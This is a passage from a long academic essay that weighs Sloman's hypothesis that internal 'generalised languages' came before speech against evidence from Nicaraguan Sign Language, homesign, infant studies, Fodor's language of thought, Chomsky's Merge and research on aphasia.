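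Much of this disagreement is over how to define "symbol". If a sign has to pass from a sender to a receiver, nothing in a crow's head that serves only the crow's own planning can be a symbol, whatever its structure. Sloman and Chappell define g-language by structure and use, so the same thing may count as g-language. Both pairs think such internal representations came before speech. Jablonka and Lamb's account of information also allows for them, because it does not require a sender. On their account, something becomes an informational input when a receiver can react to its form, and to variations in its form, in a way that serves a function. A dark cloud can therefore inform an animal about rain. If one part of a brain can be a receiver for what another part produces, internal representations carry information in this sense too.

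One substantive question is whether the earlier capacities had parts that animals could recombine. Jablonka and Lamb accept that "neurological processes and structures" underlie the ability to use symbols, but do not say whether these have compositional semantics. They could accept all the evidence about planning in animals and still doubt that any animal has a GL. The finding that 12-month-olds combined number with kind gives modest support to Sloman and Chappell on this question.

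Another substantive question is what communication added. Jablonka and Lamb say that private experience is rich, continuous and hard to convey, so people who want to communicate have to pare it down to something they can share. They think this poverty makes symbols so powerful. But an animal with no audience can also benefit from leaving things out. To treat many different berries as edible, it must ignore most of the differences between them, and a plan for reaching a tree omits most of what the animal will see on the way. Abstraction therefore does not require communication. The part of Jablonka and Lamb's argument that still holds is that different individuals must abstract in compatible ways to communicate.

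In answer to another commentator, they also make the stronger claim that mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past or future, results from the symbolic nature of human language. Since they allow that other mammals plan and imagine, they presumably mean something richer than thinking one step ahead. If they are right, public symbols greatly extended what people could think, as well as giving them a way to express it. Sloman and Chappell's argument is compatible with some such extension, but the larger it is, the less of human thought their internal languages explain.

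The exchange attracted little attention. The University of Birmingham's page for Sloman and Chappell's two-page commentary lists ten citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, which is few for a paper nearly two decades old. Scopus does not cover everything, but the low count means that few specialists have tested or criticised the idea in print, which is not evidence that it is wrong.

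### From private plans to public gestures

Because Sloman proposes that internal languages came first, he has to explain how their contents became public. In later talks, he says that carrying out a plan reveals an intention. Someone who drags one end of a log towards a stream shows anyone watching what the log is for, and a companion may pick up the other end. The person could later get help by making only the beginning of the movement, or by exaggerating it. Actions already have a structure that comes from the plan behind them, so Sloman conjectures that structured communication began with gestures and that speech came later.

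In 1746 the French philosopher Condillac proposed a version of the idea that gesture came before speech. Sloman adds a reason why gestures could carry structured meanings from the start. Observers could plausibly infer a person's aim from an action, since the infants and chimpanzees in Warneken and Tomasello's experiments evidently did so with an adult. It is harder to explain how the action became a message. A person who drags a log reveals an intention without trying to, and observers can read it as they read tracks in the mud. The movement becomes a message only if the person performs it for the observer and the observer recognises this, and a plan for moving a log includes neither condition.

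Experiments suggest that gesture has some advantage over vocal sounds as raw material for communication. *Creating a communication system from scratch* describes a study in which people who had to invent ways to convey meanings without words did better with gestures than with vocal sounds. As the paper points out, the participants already spoke a language and had modern brains. They also invented only separate labels, so the study did not test whether gestures are easier to combine into sentences. The result shows that hands are good at depicting things, which would have been useful to our ancestors, but it does not show that our ancestors relied on hands alone. Bonobos combine calls, so vocal communication with a little structure may be just as old as gestural communication.

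Sloman also cites children with Down's syndrome, some of whom learn to communicate with signs more easily than with speech. This is broadly correct. *Language and Communication in Preschool Children with Autism and Other Developmental Disorders* cites research by Caselli and others in which children with Down's syndrome were behind typically developing children in language but ahead of them in gesture. *Parent-implemented augmented communication intervention and young children with Down syndrome* notes that such children often understand language relatively well but have more trouble producing it, and that therapists have long taught them manual signs.

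These findings suggest that a child can have more to say than it can express in speech, as Sloman supposes. They are weak evidence that gesture came first in evolution, because the children have particular difficulties with speech. According to *Sign learning and its use in a co-enrollment kindergarten setting*, their visual memory is better than their auditory memory, which would make signs easier for them whether or not gesture evolved first. The same paper reports that they learned new words better when teachers used signs and speech together than when they used either alone, so the two seem to support each other. *Early predictors of language outcomes in Down syndrome* reports that signs taught at the age of two and a half may be associated with a larger vocabulary later.

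### Nicaraguan Sign Language

The best evidence about how people create a new language comes from Nicaragua. Before the 1970s, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other. Many communicated with their hearing families by homesign, a system of gestures that a deaf person develops without a sign language to learn from. Then a special school in Managua brought deaf children together. Earlier papers say that it opened in 1977, but *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* says that it was founded in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and opened to the wider public in 1979. By 1983 it had 251 deaf pupils. The teachers had little success teaching lip-reading and Spanish, but the children gestured to each other on the buses and in the playground, and their gestures developed into a new sign language.

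Sloman reads this as children creating a way to express meanings they already had. The children clearly had things to communicate and did not get their grammar from adults. This leaves open whether all the meanings came first, and why none of the children had created such a language at home.

Senghas and Coppola (2001), in *Children Creating Language*, studied how the grammar developed. They showed a two-minute cartoon to 24 signers, who then told the story to a deaf friend. The researchers counted how often the signers moved a sign away from the neutral space in front of the chest. In established sign languages, such a movement can have a grammatical function. For example, signing both "see" and "pay" towards the left can mean that the same man was seen and paid.

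Signers who joined the community after 1983 used shared locations in this way 0.88 times per verb, compared with 0.63 for those who joined earlier. The two cohorts hardly differed in how often they moved signs for other reasons. The increase came from people who had joined by the age of ten, and among those who joined later, the cohorts were about the same. The younger cohort also signed faster, although its members averaged eight years of experience with the language and the older cohort averaged 14. There were only about four signers for each combination of cohort and age group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern suggests that young children changed the grammar as they learned it.

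This is a problem for the simplest version of Sloman's reading. If the main obstacle had been lacking a way to express rich thoughts, adolescents and adults should have made the most progress, since they had more complicated thoughts and more practice. Senghas and Coppola make the same comparison and conclude that the changes depended on abilities that children have and adults largely lose. Structured thoughts may be necessary for creating a grammar, but they are evidently not enough.

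Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children creating core properties of language*, looked at how signers describe movements such as rolling down a hill. Rolling is the manner of the movement and down is its path. The two occur together, and a single gesture can show both, with a hand that circles as it descends. A signer can also use separate signs for rolling and descending. The researchers compared the signing of ten people from each of three cohorts, all of whom had started signing by the age of six, with the gestures that ten hearing Nicaraguans made while speaking Spanish. The figures are the average proportions of expressions about manner and path that used each method. One expression could use both methods, so a row can add up to more than one.

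| Group | Together in one movement | In sequence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hearing speakers' gestures | 1.00 | 0 |
| Signers who joined before 1984 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Signers who joined from 1984 to 1993 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| Signers who joined after 1993 | 0.38 | 0.73 |

Senghas and colleagues contrast language with maps, in which half the map represents half the city. On their account, the children broke map-like gestures into separate units. In Sloman's terms, they replaced a largely analogical way of describing motion with a more Fregean one. The hearing speakers' gestures offered no model for this, which suggests that the tendency to separate and order the units came from the learners.

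Getz (2015), in *The Developmental Trajectory of Combinatorial Patterning in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, objects that dividing a gesture into parts is necessary for combinatorial structure but is not evidence of it. "Roll" followed by "descend" could be just a list. Senghas and colleagues describe a pattern that looks like more than a list, "roll descend roll", in which the repeated sign encloses the other to show that the two happened at once. But people in all three cohorts used such patterns, four of the ten in the oldest and seven and six in the others, so the evidence that this structure grew over time is weaker than the evidence for separation. The shared locations in the 2001 study are a better response to Getz's objection, because the way the signs are combined there restricts what the sentence can mean.

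### What a community adds

*Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that homesigners, who have no signing community, can show manner or path on its own but do not consistently separate the two and put them in sequence. Homesigners in Turkey described about half of the relevant events with a single movement that showed both, and about a third by showing only the path. So people who have never had a language to learn from have some of the ingredients, but lack the regular method of combining them.

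Homesigners face an obstacle even though they have people to communicate with. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, point out that homesigners talk to hearing relatives and friends all their lives. But the hearing people do not fully share the system and never use the gestures among themselves. This supports Jablonka and Lamb's emphasis on convention. In a community of signers, people use the same signs with many partners, and new children learn from what older ones produce. A school can create such a community, but one can also form in a village. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes Cena, a sign language that arose among villagers living close together.

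Sloman can agree that a shared language needs a community, so this need is not evidence against internal languages. The speed with which structure appears once a community forms is some evidence in his favour. Kocab, Senghas and colleagues (2023), in *Potentially recursive structures emerge quickly when a new language community forms*, studied structures in Nicaraguan signing that may allow one phrase to contain another of the same kind, as "the brother of the wife of Tom" does. If such structures appear soon after signers come together, the signers probably did not need many generations of cultural evolution to become capable of using them. That capability could belong to a general internal language or to abilities specific to learning a communicative one, and we can't tell which from the speed alone.

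It is easier to test whether the children already had all the meanings. In a false-belief task, a participant predicts what someone with a mistaken belief will do, for example someone who doesn't know that an object was moved while they were away. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, gave signers a version that required little language. Adults who had learned the early form of Nicaraguan Sign Language as children used few signs for mental states and failed the task. Over the two years of the study, those whose language developed also got better at understanding false beliefs. These adults had lived among other people for decades, so social experience had not been enough for them to pass the task.

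Language may also affect how people think about space. In *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010) compared signers who had learned the language when it was new with others who had learned a more complex form of it ten years later. They concluded that mature spatial cognition depends on acquiring particular parts of spatial language. This bears on Sloman's hypothesis because internal languages are supposed to serve tasks such as finding one's way and locating objects. Crows and infants manage many such tasks without speech, so spoken or signed language cannot be the source of spatial representation in general, but it seems to improve what people can do with such representations.

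Gagne and Coppola compared four adult homesigners with six signers from the oldest Nicaraguan cohort and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling. The homesigners did as well as the others at saying what another person could see and how an object looked from that person's side, and on a task about a photograph that no longer matched the scene. But they did worse on false beliefs, even when the task made few demands on language. Four people are a very small sample, and some members of the other groups failed too. Still, the results suggest that the homesigners could represent a scene in two conflicting ways, as one would expect from Sloman's account, but lacked a concept of belief that people seem to acquire largely by talking with each other.

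## How the hypothesis differs from Fodor's and Chomsky's views

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking is computation over sentence-like mental symbols, which people must have before they learn to speak. He also argued that nobody can learn a new basic concept. Sloman agrees that people must have mental symbols before they learn to speak, but he disagrees with Fodor about the form of those symbols and thinks that people can gain new basic concepts.

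### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

Fodor's 1975 argument has four steps:

1. To learn a concept, a person must test hypotheses about it against experience.
2. A person can frame hypotheses only in concepts they already have.
3. So learning cannot give a person a concept that they could not already express.
4. So the basic concepts, from which a person builds the others, must be innate.

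Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, illustrate this with experiments in which people see objects of various shapes, colours and sizes and work out what an invented word such as "dax" means. To consider whether "dax" means "small or red", a learner must already have the concepts SMALL, RED and OR. The examples change only how confident the learner is in that meaning. Rule and Piantadosi compare the mind to the programming language Python. People can keep writing new Python programs forever, but no program will let Python express something it could not express before.

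Fodor applied the argument to speech. A child who learns what a word applies to must already be able to represent those things, so the child's internal language must be able to express everything the child will ever learn to say. This is a much stronger version of Sloman's argument from prerequisites. If the argument is sound, speech cannot supply any of the basic concepts, and children do not build up thought and speech step by step. Few everyday concepts seem to have definitions in simpler terms, so most would have to be basic and therefore innate. Fodor accepted this even for CARBURETTOR, but many people find it absurd.

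### Interpreters and ontology extension

Sloman replies that Fodor modelled understanding on compiled computer programs and overlooked interpreted ones. A compiler translates a whole program into machine code before the program runs. If understanding works like that, a person understands a new word by translating it into an innate language, and a word with no translation means nothing to them. An interpreter reads and carries out each instruction in turn, without producing a translation. People could likewise learn what to do with a new expression without matching it to an old one.

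This shows that understanding need not be translation, but it does not show that interpretation adds expressive power. An interpreter runs in the machine's own code, so the machine could already do whatever the interpreter does with an instruction. In 1971, the computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura showed that one can mechanically produce a compiled program from an interpreter and the program it runs. Compiling and interpreting therefore do not differ in what they allow a system to express.

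Sloman's better answer is that new concepts can get their meaning largely from their role in a theory, with only partial links to observation. A person can then gain concepts that they cannot define using the ones they already have, which is what ontology extension means. For example, a child playing with metal bars might come to think that some of them have a hidden property, with a different kind at each end. Ends of the same kind push each other away, and ends of different kinds pull together. Stroking a nail with one of these bars gives the nail the property too. No single observation defines magnetism, because a bar is still magnetic when there is nothing near it to pull, so the child grasps the concept by using the theory.

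Fodor could object that the theory itself supplies a definition of the new concept, by a method the philosopher David Lewis described in 1970. If the child's theory is T(m, o), where m is the new term and o stands for all the old ones, then m can be defined as the x such that T(x, o), or in words, "magnetism is the property that behaves like this". The definition contains only old terms and some logic, so Fodor could say that the child was able to express the concept all along. But the definition works only if exactly one property fits the theory. Sloman can reply that a child's theory is usually too loose for that, and that m gets more of its meaning later, as the theory grows and connects with more observations. He would then have to accept that the concept is partly indeterminate at first, which seems true of many children's concepts.

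In a talk printed in the Cognitive Science Society's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005), Fodor dropped the premise that most concepts are basic and argued that people cannot learn even concepts that have definitions. He reasoned that to learn BACHELOR, a person would have to confirm that it is the concept of an unmarried man. But anyone who can think about being an unmarried man already has the concept, because being able to think about something is enough for having the concept of it.

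This argument still assumes that learning a concept means testing a hypothesis about what the concept expresses. The child with the magnets instead tests predictions about bars and nails, and forms the concept while building the theory. Fodor could reply that the child has acquired the concept without learning it. He said in the same talk that an unlearned concept need not be innate, since animals acquire some things by processes such as imprinting. But as Rule and Piantadosi explain, Fodor refused to call a process "learning" when experience gives no reason for what the person acquires, as with a bump on the head. The child does have reasons, because the child keeps the theory only while its predictions succeed. Sloman's answer therefore works against the claim that nobody can learn a new basic concept.

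It works less well against the claim about expressive power. The child could build the theory only because they could already represent hidden properties, kinds and causes, and Sloman does not say where the ability to build theories came from. Rule and Piantadosi suggest this limit may not matter much. They think humans probably have no expressive power left to gain in theory, because a system that can carry out every possible computation has none to gain. But memory and time are limited, so a person who builds a useful compound concept can think things that were previously out of reach in practice. If this is right, Fodor's limit exists but does not stop people from learning new concepts. It remains unclear whether crows and infants have such general powers of computation.

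The psychologist Jean Mandler, speaking at the same Cognitive Science Society symposium, denied that infants begin by testing hypotheses. She argued that they are born with about 16 spatial notions, such as paths, contact and containers, and use these to redescribe what they see in a simpler form. Their first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving by itself, moves rhythmically and responds to other things without touching them. This account resembles a small innate GL for space, and it explains how a few elements could yield many concepts before speech. But it does not involve ontology extension, because the concept of an animal is defined in terms of the spatial notions.

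### The six properties of a language of thought

Fodor's hypothesis has changed since 1975. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum now describe a language of thought by six properties, and Sloman's generalised languages (GLs) can lack most of them.

| Property | Example | Must a GL have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | One can delete "square" from "pink square object" and leave the rest intact | No. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both colour and shape |
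| Role-filler independence | "John" is the same symbol in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" | No. Moving a tree symbol on a map changes the location it represents |
| Predicate-argument structure | "John smokes" applies a predicate to John, and is true or false | No. A picture can be accurate without having a subject and a predicate |
| Logical operators | NOT, AND, OR, IF | No |
| Inferential promiscuity | The mind can use the representation in inferences automatically and without speech | In part. A user must be able to predict, plan or infer with a GL, but not by rules of logic |
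| Abstract content | A symbol for a bottle of no particular shape or colour | No |

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues suspect that many or all of these properties are individually unnecessary for a language of thought, and conjecture only that they tend to occur together. Like Sloman, they require compositional structure, and they accept that maps arguably have it too. A typical language of thought is therefore a GL, but the reverse need not be true. Smolensky's method of multiplying vectors falls between the two because, according to Quilty-Dunn and colleagues, it does not preserve the identity of the original symbols when it combines them, and so lacks role-filler independence.

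The new version is closer to Sloman's view of learning than to Fodor's. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not claim that most concepts are innate, and they allow that children may acquire some of them through language. They also expect different species, and even different systems in one brain, to have different languages of thought. Their main remaining disagreement with Sloman is about the form of internal languages. If they are right, an animal with some of the six properties probably has more of them, and its internal language may be quite like speech, but Sloman's definition does not support these predictions.

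Fei Xu, a developmental psychologist, objects in a commentary on their article that infants' early knowledge of objects is not in the format of a language of thought. Her evidence comes from experiments in which, for example, a duck comes out from behind a screen and goes back, and then a ball does the same. Infants of 12 months infer from the difference between the objects that there are two, but infants of ten months do not. The younger infants can make the inference for some broader categories, such as when they see a doll's head and then a dog's head, but not when they see two different dolls' heads. Xu thinks that learning words may change the format, because infants hear many names for things during their first year.

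Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that the evidence about categories such as "duck" is not decisive for infants under 12 months. They suggest that younger infants may record what an object looks like but fail to use the information when reasoning about what is behind the screen. They also cite an experiment by Barbara Pomiechowska and Teodora Gliga (2021) with 12-month-olds who did not know the words for things such as feathers and guitars. After the infants saw examples sorted by category without names, their brains responded differently to a change of category than to a change within a category. The infants evidently did not need a word for each category, but they had heard a year of speech, so the experiment does not rule out a more general effect of language.

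Xu's objection does not conflict with Sloman's definition, because infants' early knowledge of objects could take the form of a map-like GL. Hochmann (2023), in *Incomplete language-of-thought in infancy*, similarly finds no convincing evidence that infants represent abstract relations by discrete symbols, but a GL does not require such symbols. However, if learning words gives infants a more speech-like format, then much of what makes human thought powerful comes from communication, in line with the step-by-step account.

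Even adults' thinking may not fit the six properties well. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, cites a nonverbal task in which people had to sort pictures by who was acting and who was acted upon. About 40 per cent did not work out the rule in the time allowed, which is surprising if everyone's thoughts mark these roles with separate symbols. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues respond to a related point about errors in logic by attributing the errors to how the mind handles beliefs rather than to the format of the beliefs. If Lupyan is right, Sloman's looser notion describes adult thinking better than Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' notion does. People could also speak in discrete symbols without thinking in them, so the structure of speech would be poor evidence about the structure of an internal language.

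### Chomsky's language acquisition device

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), the linguist Noam Chomsky asked what a child would need to work out a grammar from the sentences they hear. He proposed an innate language acquisition device, which must be able to represent speech sounds and sentence structure. It also needs a restricted set of possible grammars, a way to work out what each grammar implies about a given sentence, and a method for choosing among those that fit.

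Sloman discusses this device in his slides and says the truth is "somewhere in between and back to front". He places it in between because genomes supply devices for acquiring GLs, which extend themselves as the child uses them, rather than a complete device for grammar or a blank capacity for learning. He considers Chomsky's view back to front because a child who learns to talk is extending a GL they already have.

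Chomsky's language acquisition device needs something like an internal language, since it must represent the structure of a sentence before the child knows any grammar. Sloman can fairly ask what those representations are and whether the child also uses them to see and act. But Chomsky's proposal has the advantage of being more specific. If the set of possible grammars is restricted, there should be invented languages that children cannot learn in the normal way, and linguists can try to identify them. Sloman does not say what his self-extending devices would be unable to acquire. He also needs to explain why young children changed Nicaraguan Sign Language more than adolescents did.

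### Chomsky's later view

Chomsky's later work came much closer to Sloman's view of what language is for. In *The Faculty of Language*, Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch (2002) divided the capacity for language into a broad part, which includes hearing, vocal control and concepts, and a narrow part, which other animals lack. They suggested that the narrow part may consist only of recursion, the ability to put structures inside structures of the same kind without limit. They also suggested that recursion may have first evolved for something other than communication, such as navigation, number or social relations. An animal might be able to use recursion to navigate but not for anything else, while in humans it might have become available to thought in general.

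Robert Berwick and Chomsky (2016) developed a bolder account in *Why Only Us*. At its centre is an operation called Merge, which takes two items and forms a set of them:

Merge(X, Y) = {X, Y}

Merge forms the set {read, books} from "read" and "books", and can then combine this set with something else, and so on without limit. The sets are hierarchical but unordered. English puts the verb before its object and Japanese puts it after, but on this account they differ only in how speakers externalise the same structure, that is, turn it into sound or sign. Berwick and Chomsky think Merge appeared through a small change in the brain of one individual, between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. That person could plan and reason better, even with nobody to talk to. Externalisation came later, when enough of the person's descendants had Merge.

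One of Berwick and Chomsky's arguments concerns the sentence "Instinctively, birds that fly swim." It means that the birds swim by instinct, even though "fly" is the nearer verb. A rule that picked the nearest verb would be easy for a listener to apply, but speakers follow the structure instead. Berwick and Chomsky infer that the core of language has hierarchy without word order, and so was not designed for communication. The example is good evidence that grammar depends on structure, but weaker evidence about grammar's purpose. If people already had structured thoughts, a system for communicating them would also need to show which action was instinctive, so the example fits Sloman's account at least as well.

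Sloman, like Berwick and Chomsky, holds that internal structure came before speech, but he is describing a different system. He attributes internal languages to many animals, so he must place their origin long before humans, whereas Berwick and Chomsky limit their internal system to humans and date it to the last 200,000 years. An internal language in Sloman's sense can be a map-like representation that serves sight and movement as well as thought. Berwick and Chomsky's system is the core of human language, and Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list them among the theorists who reduce language-like thought to natural language.

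Both accounts could be partly true. A crow might have a GL without Merge, since a GL's structures need not nest without limit. Thore Bergman and colleagues (2003) found signs of limited nesting in baboons, which rank individuals within families and families within the troop. When the researchers played recordings that implied a change of rank, the baboons reacted more strongly to changes between families than to changes within one. Two fixed levels are far less than the unlimited nesting Merge allows, but they make it less plausible that hierarchy in thought began from nothing in one human. They also fit the 2002 proposal about social relations better than they fit the 2016 book.

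### Evidence from the brain

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) deny that language is for thinking. In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, they describe a network of brain areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds when people understand or produce sentences but responds little when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or think about other people's minds. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, can still do such tasks. Other people have impaired reasoning but relatively intact language. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought.

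This supports Sloman's hypothesis, which requires complex thought to be possible without a communicative language. The article's title sounds like a rejection of his view only because its use of "language" excludes GLs. But the evidence does not show what format people use when they think without communicative language. A person with aphasia who plays chess might use a language of thought, a diagram-like representation, or a network of associations with no clear parts.

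Arithmetic is more informative because it has its own structure. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia who had trouble understanding sentences in which word order shows who did what to whom. The men could still tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems with nested brackets. They had lost much of their grammar but could still represent nested structures and the order of their parts. This comes close to showing that a GL can function without speech, although the men had learned arithmetic with the help of language.

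The same evidence is a problem for Berwick and Chomsky, because if the core of language is what people think with, losing language should seriously damage thought. A defender can reply that aphasia damages externalisation, or access to the core system, and leaves Merge intact, which would explain why patients can still handle brackets in arithmetic. But a system that still works for arithmetic after grammar is lost no longer looks specific to language. It looks more like the general internal language that Sloman proposes, or like the recursion described in the 2002 paper after it became available to thought in general.

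Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that languages have features that make communication efficient. For example, common words tend to be short, and closely related words tend to appear near each other. This argument is less damaging to Berwick and Chomsky, who can attribute these features to externalisation. It hardly affects Sloman's hypothesis, because nobody disputes that communicative languages serve communication. Words can become shorter through use over a few generations, so their length is weak evidence of how the capacity for language evolved.

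Evidence from adults cannot settle which came first in a child. Every patient with aphasia had used language for decades before losing it, and an ability that no longer needs language may have needed it to develop. Reasoning about false beliefs could be one such ability. In adults it relies mainly on areas outside the language network, but the Nicaraguan signers got better at it as their language developed.
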